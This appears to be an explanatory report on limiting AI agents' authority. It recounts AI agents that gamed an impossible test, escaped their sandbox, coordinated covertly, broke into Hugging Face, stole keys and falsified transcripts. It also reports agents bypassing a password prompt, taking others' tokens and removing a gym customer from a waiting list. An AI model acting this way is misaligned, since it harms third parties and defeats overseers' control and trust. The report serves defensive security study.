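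Irregular cites two cases from outside its own experiments. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server was blocked by a password prompt and found another way to gain root privileges, according to a Reddit post. In the other case, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it knew belonged to a different user. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports what it calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his AI assistant to book a place in a sold-out fitness class.

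### Whether ordinary identity management is enough

Some security specialists see agents as one more kind of account to manage, though one that works faster than a person. According to Darktrace's *AI agents securing the path from intent to action*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concentrates on identity, permissions, monitoring and response, with relatively little on how models behave. Darktrace sells security software, but its description fits much of the evidence.

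Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy, and it involved no AI. The attack on GitHub users depended on a token with far too many rights, and the 200 ungranted pairs arose because the shared agent did not check who was asking. At MegaCorp, the backup agent could read an administrator's password, and anyone who read the wiki's source code could forge an administrator's login. A human intruder could have used either mistake, although Irregular says that MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards and that its agents operated under least privilege.

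Parisel argues that least privilege is insufficient because agents can combine, approve and amplify permissions. However, Marta's firm lost its payroll through a combination of individually harmless permissions before it had any agents. Parisel's criticism applies more to the habit of reviewing permissions one at a time than to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, which concerns the whole set of rights a job requires. An attack graph that includes agents, and the folders and messages through which they influence each other, could reveal many of the combinations Parisel warns about.

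Christodorescu and colleagues point out that limiting an agent's permissions is harder than limiting a phone app's, because an agent's purpose changes with each request. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent asked to comment on a software issue needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user next asks for a summary, the agent no longer needs to write. A person or a program has to work out the new limits, perhaps after the agent has already read untrusted text. Ordinary identity management, in which administrators review roles a few times a year, was not designed for permissions that change with each request.

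Even an agent with only the permissions it needs can misuse them. If the purchasing agent has to read suppliers' emails, consult the price list and send replies, least privilege allows all three. A hidden instruction in a supplier's email can then make the agent send the whole price list to a competitor without exceeding its permissions. Removing its access to payroll would stop it from sending payroll data, but the firm would still need a separate rule about who may receive the price list.

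## How AI agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of these tasks. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and some reached the internet by exploiting flaws in a service that supplied their software packages.

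The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's own conclusion that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by staff of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They could already produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed without accessing Hugging Face's systems.

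Their route through the company looked like this:

data-processing worker → its node → stored credentials → connected clusters → private network → source code

The table shows how long the main steps took. The times for the node and the connected clusters come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), and the others from OpenAI.

| Authority gained | Time (UTC) | Since the first command on a worker |
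|---|---|---|
| Running commands on a worker | 11 July, 16:07 | – |
| Root on a node | 11 July, 19:53 | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| A key to the private network | 11 July, 20:18 | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Administrator of connected clusters | 11 July, 22:43 | 6 hours 36 minutes |
| Copies of private source code | 13 July, 00:50 | 32 hours 43 minutes |

### The worker and its node

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that process the datasets its users upload. On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The agents used exposed accounts like these and flaws in the processing software to read a worker's files and then to run commands on it. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

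Hugging Face has since fixed the flaws, but a worker that opens strangers' files is likely to have more, and its owner should plan for it to be compromised. If Hugging Face had run each job in its own virtual machine with no long-lived credentials, the agents would have found little to take.

The agents got from a worker into a privileged container and became root on at least one node. Two controls could have stopped them, namely not running privileged containers alongside programs that handle outsiders' data, and preventing containers from getting the node's credentials through the metadata service. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked containers from the metadata service only after the attack.

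Restricted node permissions did limit what one agent could reach. It had taken over a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for that worker's node, which let it read information about the node and the container it was using. The cluster refused its attempts to list resources more widely or read the cluster's secrets, because the node had only the rights it needed to manage what ran on it.

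The refusal did not protect the rest of the cluster, because other agents used node credentials to request tokens for service accounts. At least one worker's service account could read a credential that gave access to other clusters. To prevent this, Hugging Face would have had to limit those accounts as strictly as it had limited the node.

### Stored credentials and connected clusters

The clusters' secrets included database passwords, a key to the company's code, tokens for its messaging system and dozens of keys for outside services. A program that processes datasets needs very few of these. If each service account could have read only its own program's secrets, taking over a worker would have exposed only those.

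The agents also took a signing key, forged a token, and used the token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Limiting access to secrets would have helped here too, but a signing key needs stronger protection. A firm can keep it in a separate service that signs tokens on request and never releases the key. An intruder might still trick the service into signing something, but could not take the key and use it elsewhere.

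The credential for the other clusters belonged to a connector, a tool that Hugging Face used to manage access to them. noze reports that somebody had mistakenly put the connector's account in a group with unrestricted administrator rights. It considers this one line of configuration more valuable to the agents at that moment than all the unknown software flaws they exploited. OpenAI dates the agents' access to these clusters somewhat later, around midnight, and says that they initially had a read-only view. Early on 12 July they created a privileged container in another cluster, which showed that they could also make changes.

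Hugging Face could have found the mistake by listing the group's members. A separate credential for each cluster would have limited the damage even if nobody had found the mistake, much as splitting the helpdesk account did in the example with 100 workstations.

### The private network and the source code

One of the secrets was a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved devices join the company's internal network over the internet. The agents used the key to enrol an outside machine they controlled. According to noze, the key was meant for automated software builds, and the agents could use it to reach 181 devices. This does not mean they controlled those devices, but a build system has no obvious need to contact so many.

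A single-use enrolment key would have been useless to the agents if Hugging Face had already used it. The company could also have required a person to approve each new device, or allowed build machines to connect only to the few systems they use. The network partly protected the company's code repositories, but that protection no longer kept the agents out once their machine had joined. A zero trust design would have checked the device and the account again at the repository.

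The agents downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they used another stolen key to change a private repository, propose adding the change to the company's software and start an automated build. The proposal was closed, and the change was never released. If the program that owned the key only had to read code, Hugging Face could have given it read-only access. The company could also have required approval before building a proposed change.

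The harm was small compared with the access the agents gained. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar test. It found its published models and packages unaltered. The agents had little use for anything beyond those datasets, so the limited harm is better evidence of their aims than of the company's defences.

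### Why accounts of the duration differ

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, spanning about four and a half days from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That period includes the time the agents spent preparing on an outside machine. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that they spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. This fits OpenAI's records, which show that the agents first obtained a worker's private settings at 04:38 on 11 July.

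Two shorter figures describe parts of that stay. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder moved into several clusters "over a weekend", and 11 July was a Saturday. OpenAI says the intruder took under 13 hours to go from first running code on one worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters. That is longer than the time to the connector in the table, probably because it also includes creating the privileged container early on Sunday.

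noze gives the number of actions for each day. About 28% took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got anything out of a worker, and 44% on 11 July alone. That day's 7,677 actions average about five a minute. The true number is higher, since Hugging Face could count only what it recovered, mainly from logs on the outside machine.

### How many agents took part

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and files. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those 700 were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but OpenAI had switched off the public version's safeguards for the test.

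Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. The reviewers think some outside process stopped them, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the following day. By then the attack had already lost most of its strength, and nobody knows how far it would have gone if the other agents had kept running.

The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and read from about 1,300 agent transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not assess how far the agents had compromised Hugging Face, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. They also had not seen OpenAI's report, so their review does not confirm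 that report's figures for workers, nodes or clusters.

The reviewers' data had gaps, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it made mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agent counts are probably about right, since they are based largely on a record of the messages, but the descriptions of what the agents intended are less certain.

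### Three alerts at OpenAI

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network for machines to connect to. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They saw that the agents were exchanging messages through the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had made themselves administrators of that service the day before.

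The package service then failed under the agents' heavy use, which triggered an alert on 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that the agents had administrator control. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the functions that the agents had exploited. However, the incident response leaders did not realise how significant the communication between agents was.

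OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but it had given similar agents, with the same impossible tasks, access to a complicated service that could reach the outside. Cutting the test runs off from the service, as OpenAI did after the third alert, would have protected against undiscovered flaws too.

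That alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, flagged unusual identity requests from accounts connected to the package service. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, but agents in later test runs were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Some of them used a signing key that other agents had stolen on 13 July, which still worked because OpenAI had not noticed the theft.

Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. They also used a publicly known kernel flaw to become root on a node and created a new administrator account. Whoever received the alert may have needed some of that time to understand it, but a rule to pause any test run linked to such an alert would have prevented much of the damage.

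OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate afterwards, knowing what to look for. The harder problem was that on 27 June staff had the alert, understood much of what was happening and let the run continue.

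### Detection and response at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's security systems also raised alerts during the attack, but noze reports that nobody connected them or raised their priority soon enough. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says the agents' early probes each looked too minor to escalate. Hugging Face eventually detected the intrusion by using AI to sort and link the alerts. It has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

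Responders then tried to analyse the agents' logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards rejected the logs because they contained real attack commands. The responders instead used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

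Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised nodes and tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept. Lee says the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, because leftover test code looked just like malware designed to hide in an operating system. Hugging Face's response team reviewed the account of the incident that he helped write.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating its third alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them.

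Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July. If it had not looked into its third alert, Hugging Face might have kept searching for a criminal group.

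### Whether the threat has changed

OpenAI calls the incident a critical shift. In its view, defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that an attacker can follow only a few leads at a time. It expects that criminals will soon use groups of agents deliberately.

Several specialists at SANS saw less that was new. In the SANS Institute's panel summary, *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, Joshua Wright says he found no new kind of technique in the attack and rates the agents well below the best human intruders. They made some clever moves but also kept repeating the same actions. Rich Mogull, on the same panel, thinks the only new behaviour was the large number of agents working at once. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* instead identifies the lack of human direction as new, and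 warns that OpenAI benefits from making its models look powerful.

The agents' path through Hugging Face mostly supports the panel. In the clusters, a worker's account could read the connector's credential, and the connector had unrestricted rights by mistake. OpenAI's claim that its agents defeated "hardened production environments" is therefore generous. An ordinary intruder could have exploited both weaknesses, and ordinary controls would have prevented that. OpenAI itself says that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

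The individual steps of the attack were not especially fast, though people often describe it as happening at machine speed. The agents took nearly four hours to get from a worker to root on a node, while the criminals CrowdStrike tracked in 2025 needed 29 minutes on average to reach a second system. These are different kinds of step, so the comparison is rough. More notably, hundreds of agents could try different routes at once and share whatever worked, for days, without anybody planning it. That many attempts are much more likely to find a misconfiguration that a human team might never have tested.

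OpenAI's argument is strongest on unknown flaws. After its staff closed one hole in the package service, the agents found another within days, so a defence that depends on fixing each known flaw may fail quickly against agents like these. But the conditions were unusual, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards, launched tens of thousands of agents and let some run for days on tasks they could not complete. Ciaran Martin, another member of the SANS panel, cautions against drawing general conclusions from circumstances that should rarely recur.

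It is also unclear how easily defenders would notice a deliberate attack of this kind. The panel describes the agents as loud, since nobody had told them to be quiet, but Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, thought they behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). A criminal could instruct agents to make fewer attempts and avoid repeating themselves, which would leave defenders with fewer alerts to connect. Lee therefore recommends placing many decoy credentials, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones.

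## Giving an AI agent only the authority its task needs

A firm has more control over an agent it installs than over an intruder's, because it decides which credentials the agent gets and where its requests go. Suppose Marta asks the purchasing agent to answer a supplier's email about the price of three bearings. The firm can limit the possible damage in six steps:

1. Give the agent its own identity, which no person or other agent shares.
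2. Send Marta's identity with every request the agent makes for her.
3. Issue short-lived credentials that cover only this task.
4. Check each action and its details in a program outside the model.
5. Run the agent where it can reach only the services it needs.
6. Have a person approve any action that is costly or hard to undo.

The later steps depend on the earlier ones. For example, the checking program cannot apply Marta's rights if it cannot identify her as the requester.

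### The agent's identity and the requester's

If several agents share an account, the firm cannot tell which one opened a file, and it cannot shut one out without stopping the rest. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, which advises on cyber security, and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance recommends that developers give each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys and certificates, according to GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

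The details are less settled. In February 2026 the NCCoE, a US government centre run by NIST, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which lists open questions about what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should last longer than one task, and how firms should issue and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre has since released a summary of the comments and is seeking more feedback to help set its project's scope, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. For now, a firm can keep one lasting identity per agent, so that its logs stay comparable, and issue new credentials for each task.

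A separate identity does not fix the shared agent with 50 users, whose account could read all five departments' records. For that, the agent has to prove who is asking. When Marta signs in, the login system gives her a signed token. The agent presents this token together with its own credential and receives a new token that names them both. The records server then allows only actions that appear in all three of these sets (∩ means the overlap):

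Marta's rights ∩ the agent's rights ∩ the task's permissions

This rule cuts the person-department pairs that staff can reach through the agent from 250 to the 50 that the firm granted. The log also shows both names. Marta's name must come from the signed token. If the agent could type a name into its request, an instruction hidden in an email could make it enter a payroll clerk's name instead.

An attacker can still inject text that makes the agent misuse the rights of whoever is using it. An attacker who emails all 50 staff could therefore reach all five departments' records, one requester at a time.

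### Credentials outside the agent's reach

A model can repeat any text it has read. If an agent's instructions contain a password or key, or the agent can open a file that holds one, somebody may be able to prompt the agent to reveal it.

METR (2026) describes a theft of this kind from one of its own researchers. In March 2026 the researcher was running agents on a rented cloud machine that was meant to require a Google login. AI had written much of the app, and a fault in it silently switched off the login check, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app, probably by searching newly registered websites, and asked an agent for the key to its model provider, which the agent gave them. The attacker also added their own login key to the machine.

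Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to run publicly available models. METR puts the value of that usage at about $600,000, none of which it paid, because the provider had given it the credits for free. METR found that the attacker had taken nothing except the key.

The theft used up about $29,000 in credits a day, but METR was accustomed to heavy usage from its own experiments and received no bill. It also could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where it can, and now reviews the security of any app that researchers want to put online.

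A gateway can keep such a key away from the agent. It is a separate program that holds the key, adds it to the agent's requests and forwards them to the provider, so the agent never sees the key and cannot reveal it. The gateway has to run on a different machine from the agent, since METR's attacker also had access to the agent's machine and could have read a key stored there.

With a gateway, the attacker could still have sent requests through the agent. But they could not have taken the key elsewhere, and METR could have stopped them by shutting down one machine. The gateway could also have counted requests and enforced a daily limit, which the provider did not offer.

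### Checks outside the model

Firms often put rules such as "never send the price list outside the firm" in an agent's instructions. The model processes these rules as more text, and later text may override them. A dependable check has to run in a program that the model cannot change or override.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's model to an untrusted user and the program that runs its tools to a kernel. They examined four widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context. The agents also checked file access at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so an intruder who takes over that code can bypass the check. OpenSSH avoids this by putting its privileged part in a separate process.

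The checking program has to look at an action's arguments, which are details such as the recipient, the file or the amount. Ji and colleagues showed why in a simulated smart home using CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the actions from the user's request alone and a second model processes untrusted text. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house and said that her ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to that message. The agent followed the right plan, reading the message and then granting access, but it granted access to the attacker. A check of only the tools' names and order would not have detected the attack.

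For Marta's request, the firm could let the agent reply only to the address that sent the email, without attachments. A hidden instruction to send the price list to a competitor would then fail even if the model followed it. The instruction might still make the agent quote the wrong price. A simple rule also can't check some tool arguments, such as which ID belongs to the daughter. No program can work that out from an untrusted message, so the ID must come from a reliable record or a person must confirm it.

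These checks work only if the agent cannot bypass them. The firm should run the agent in a container or virtual machine that can reach other systems only through the gateway, and delete that environment after the task. The gateway needs as much protection as any shared server, since OpenAI's agents escaped through the one service they were allowed to use.

The agent's memory needs isolation too. A web page might contain an instruction to grant access to the user's location at the next request. If the system stores that text without recording that it came from a web page, it will miss the attack. Ji and colleagues clear the agent's memory after each request and restore only the entries needed for the next one, with a record of where each came from. They also keep each user's history separate.

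### Four ways to set permissions

The firm still has to decide what the checking program should allow. Four designs put that decision in different hands:

| Design | Who sets the policy | Where the check happens | When the task changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | An administrator, once for each job | At the server that holds the data | The agent keeps all the role's rights |
| Permissions computed for each task | An administrator sets the outer limit, and a program chooses within it | At the service that issues credentials, before work starts | The program has to choose again |
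| Mandatory access control | A developer or security team | Between the agent and its tools | The same rules apply to the new actions |
| Capabilities | Whoever already holds a right and passes it on | At the resource, which accepts only the matching ticket | Somebody has to hand over another ticket |

A fixed role is the simplest to run, but it gives the agent every permission that any purchasing task might need. In mandatory access control, central rules apply to everyone, and even a file's owner cannot waive them. This suits agents because an injected instruction cannot create an exception to the rules.

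With capabilities, Marta could give the agent one ticket to read the supplier's email and another to reply to it, much as Hardy wanted customers to give the compiler a ticket for their output file. The agent would have no general right to send email. But capabilities are awkward when nobody knows in advance which file the agent will need. Noyan (2026) also points out in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that classical capability systems trust a program to look after its own credentials. Noyan argues that a language model does not deserve this trust, so a separate service should decide what access it gets.

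A firm can combine these designs. A role can set the outer limit, a program can narrow it for each task, and mandatory rules can forbid dangerous combinations.

### Tests of mandatory access control

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues described SEAgent, a mandatory access control system they had built. It labels each tool with properties such as how sensitive its actions are and whether its output may contain unfiltered text from outside. During a request, it records how information passes between users, agents, tools and document stores, and checks this record against its rules before each tool call. One rule blocks an agent that has read unfiltered outside text from making a sensitive change.

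Ideally, tool developers would label their own tools. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The researchers wrote the rules themselves. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, so it won't stop a harmful action that the rules miss.

The table compares SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that gives each tool its own isolated model. It shows how often attacks succeeded in two sets of simulated tasks. Ranges cover different kinds of harm and, for IsolateGPT, different places where the planted text entered the system.

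| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in AgentDojo (74 tools) | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Hidden instructions in InjecAgent (80 tools) | 7.19–46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Text planted in a document store, added to InjecAgent | 49.67–80.00% | 3.27–54.55% | 0% |

The zeros depend on correct labels. The attacks also came mostly from existing test sets, so nobody had designed them to get around SEAgent's rules. A determined attacker would look for a mislabelled tool or a path that no rule covers.

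To measure the effect on ordinary work, the researchers used API-Bank, a set of harmless tasks with 52 tools. They counted the share of tool calls that matched the expected answer, including the arguments, and the share of tasks that SEAgent wrongly treated as attacks:

| Tools needed | Correct calls, no defence | Correct calls, SEAgent | Wrongful refusals, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
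| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

The 5.13% comes from only two refusals. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to prevent such refusals. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let an attacker's text through.

Ji and colleagues obtained these figures by rewriting each conversation as a single request and switching off SEAgent's memory. With the original conversations and the memory on, SEAgent got 68.29% of calls right overall, compared with 72.97% for the undefended agent. They call this difference modest, but on two-tool tasks accuracy fell from 74.39% without SEAgent to 50.00% with it. They did not report wrongful refusals for this version.

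Refusals could be far more common at a real firm than in the test. Marta's agent has to read an outside email and then send a reply. If the firm labels sending email as even moderately sensitive, the rule against acting on outside text would block the agent's main job. The firm would have to write an exception, for instance for replies to the original sender.

### A test of permissions computed for each task

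Noyan's September 2026 study tested whether a program can predict which permissions a task needs from its description. A language model generated 600 task descriptions for six departments of an invented company. Each had a label listing which of 15 permissions the task needed. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100.

Noyan gave each permission a risk score from 1 to 3, so an agent with all 15 scored 31. The table shows the average score that remained under each arrangement:

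| Permissions granted | Average risk score | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 | – |
| Those of the department's role | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Those in both the role and the model's prediction | 4.85 | 84.4% |

The 84.4% figure overstates the system's performance because it counts useful permissions that the system wrongly removed. In 23% of tasks, the agent would have lacked at least one permission it needed. The model's mistakes accounted for 21%, and the role limits for the rest. Few firms would give every agent all 15 permissions, so the role's permissions are a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the model's predictions removed about 78% of the remaining risk score.

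Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. No version met both conditions. In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones in 42%, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large.

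Noyan also wrote rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. The rules had no effect while the prediction model was working. Without the model, they lowered the risk score of three departments' roles by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the pair. A system that waited until an agent tried to use the second permission could have allowed those 56 tasks, but Noyan has not tested one.

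The study measured only how well the granted permissions matched the labels. No agent carried out any of the tasks and nobody attacked the system, so the results do not show whether attacks would succeed or whether agents could complete their work. They also do not show what happens when an attacker influences the description. To reduce that risk, the firm should compute permissions from Marta's own request before the agent opens the supplier's email.

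Even perfect predictions of which permissions a task needs would leave the agent with some that an injected instruction could misuse. By Noyan's figures, only about a tenth of the risk score that remained with RoBERTa-large came from unnecessary permissions. The rest came from permissions the tasks needed.

### Tasks that change or are unclear

If Marta writes "deal with the supplier's email", she might want a summary, a reply or an order for new bearings. The safest start is to let the agent read the email and ask her what she wants. If the agent later needs more authority, the service that issues credentials can grant it for a limited time, as with temporary administrator rights for people.

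In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege*, Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to manage these changes. The agent starts with a small baseline of rights. Its owner sets a wider limit up to which the agent can borrow more, and the firm's security staff forbid certain combinations of rights. Borrowed rights expire, and they use up a budget while the agent holds them. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use, so it has a reason to choose a weaker tool and give back rights it has finished with.

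The cost depends on how powerful the right is. In one suggested scale, reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administration as 9. It also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by a multiplier:

s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

Here φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination of rights that the agent would hold. One such combination is the right to read untrusted input, the right to read sensitive data, and the right to communicate externally or change something. Holding one of these three rights gives a multiplier of 1.5, and holding two gives 3. The system refuses to grant the third. Giving up a right does not lower the count, because the agent may still remember what it read.

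Under this rule, the purchasing agent could not finish Marta's task alone, because the task requires all three: reading an outside email, consulting a confidential price list and sending a reply. The agent could draft the reply for Marta to send.

Parkinson and colleagues propose this but have run no experiments on it. Showing models the prices may not lead them to choose cheaper options. The limits would still hold, because the service that issues credentials enforces them.

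An agent can also understand the aim but choose an unacceptable way to reach it. ASD (2026) discusses an AI assistant that, to get its user a place in a fitness class in Australia, made bookings further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The gym's system should presumably have refused to let one customer remove another. The assistant should also have had to ask its user before doing anything that affected somebody else.

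### Human approval

Under the joint guidance, high-impact actions still need human approval, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. For a purchasing agent, these might include making payments, deleting records, changing access rights and sending messages to a new outside address.

Approval is weak protection if people give it automatically, as users of Anthropic's coding agent may have done when they approved 93% of prompts. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each prompt takes 15 seconds to read properly, checking them all would take a reviewer 50 minutes, and the reviewer would soon stop reading. Checking only ten would take two and a half minutes. An organization can reduce the number of prompts by blocking actions the agent should never take and allowing routine ones within narrow limits, so that people see only the cases that need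 judgement.

The approval prompt should come from the checking program and show the exact recipient, text and attachments. A summary written by the agent could leave out the important part, particularly if the agent is following an injected instruction. The approval should cover only the action shown, so that the agent cannot change the recipient afterwards.

SEAgent can prompt the user about a suspicious action, and it blocks the action unless the user allows it. But the user can also choose to always allow the same pattern, so one careless click could create a permanent exception that disables a protection. A firm that offers this choice should give such exceptions an end date and have someone else review them.

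Approvers also need to understand what they are approving. Marta can tell whether a quoted price is right, but she may not recognise a harmful change to a database, so requests for database changes should go to the database's administrator.

### Delegation to other agents

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a second agent to find an old contract. The second agent needs to read the contracts folder but not to send email, so the first should not pass on the right to send email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from the user through the firm, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tool. In a well-designed chain, rights can stay the same or shrink at each step but never grow.

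The credentials have to enforce this. If the second agent uses its own broad account, it becomes a confused deputy for the first. It should instead receive a new token that identifies Marta and both agents and allows only the search.

Surapani and colleagues recommend recording where information came from, in addition to the chain of delegation. A tool call should run only if the chain of delegation shows that Marta could authorize it and the record of sources shows that her request, not a stranger's email, prompted it.

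Ji and colleagues give an example in which the first agent lacks the permission the attack needs. A user installs a search agent from an outside supplier, and hidden instructions in it tell it to ask for the front door to be opened before each search. The search agent cannot operate the lock, so it messages the smart-lock agent, which opens the door if nothing blocks the request. SEAgent blocked the request because its record showed a path from an unverified agent through the smart-lock agent to the lock.

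That was a single case study, since the researchers found no large test set for such attacks. They also ran SEAgent on 60 multi-agent travel and mortgage tasks, where it met more of the tasks' goals than an unprotected system (74.24% against 71.97% for travel, and 63.11% against 52.46% for mortgages). But a language model simulated the tools and the researchers applied no security rules, so these figures do not show how many tasks agents would complete with the protection on.

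An agent should not be able to escape a limit by handing work to a sub-agent. In Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, sub-agents inherit the record of what their parent has already read, so an agent that has seen a confidential price list cannot start a sub-agent that is treated as having seen nothing.

Limiting the combined effect of many small, permitted actions is harder. If an agent may look up one price per request, 500 requests could reveal the whole list. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the main unsolved problems are limiting these combined effects and checking actions as they happen. They found few documented deployments in which a firm could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person challenge it afterwards.

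### Official advice on deployment

ASD (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, strictly control their privileges and monitor them continuously. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* also warns against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. On this advice, Marta's firm should not connect any agent to its payroll database, even through an account that enforces each requester's access rights.

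That is stricter than many firms will want, but it is reasonable as long as the best results for defences come from simulations. In the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list least privilege, traceable identity and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. They say that the supporting evidence varies considerably between principles and that multi-agent systems are still being researched.

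GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that ASD's July advice on using agents for cyber defence recommends increasing their autonomy only as confidence in them grows. The firm could do the same with its purchasing agent, starting with draft replies that Marta sends herself. If she rarely has to correct them, and planted instructions fail to make the agent leak the price list in tests, the firm could let it answer known suppliers directly and still require approval for replies to everyone else.

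## Testing whether a foothold can still spread

A firm can use an assumed-breach test to find out whether its defences work together. Authorized testers attack from a foothold the firm gives them, so they spend no time breaking in. The firm measures what they reach, how long each step takes, which steps its staff notice, and how soon the testers lose access.

Suppose the engineering firm gives two testers Marta's account and computer. It also adds a dummy record to the payroll database, so that they can prove they got there without reading anyone's salary. The day might go like this:

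| Time | What the testers do | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Sign in as Marta | – |
| 09:50 | Become administrator of her computer | Notices nothing |
| 11:10 | Enter the file server as the technician | Receives an alert at 11:25 |
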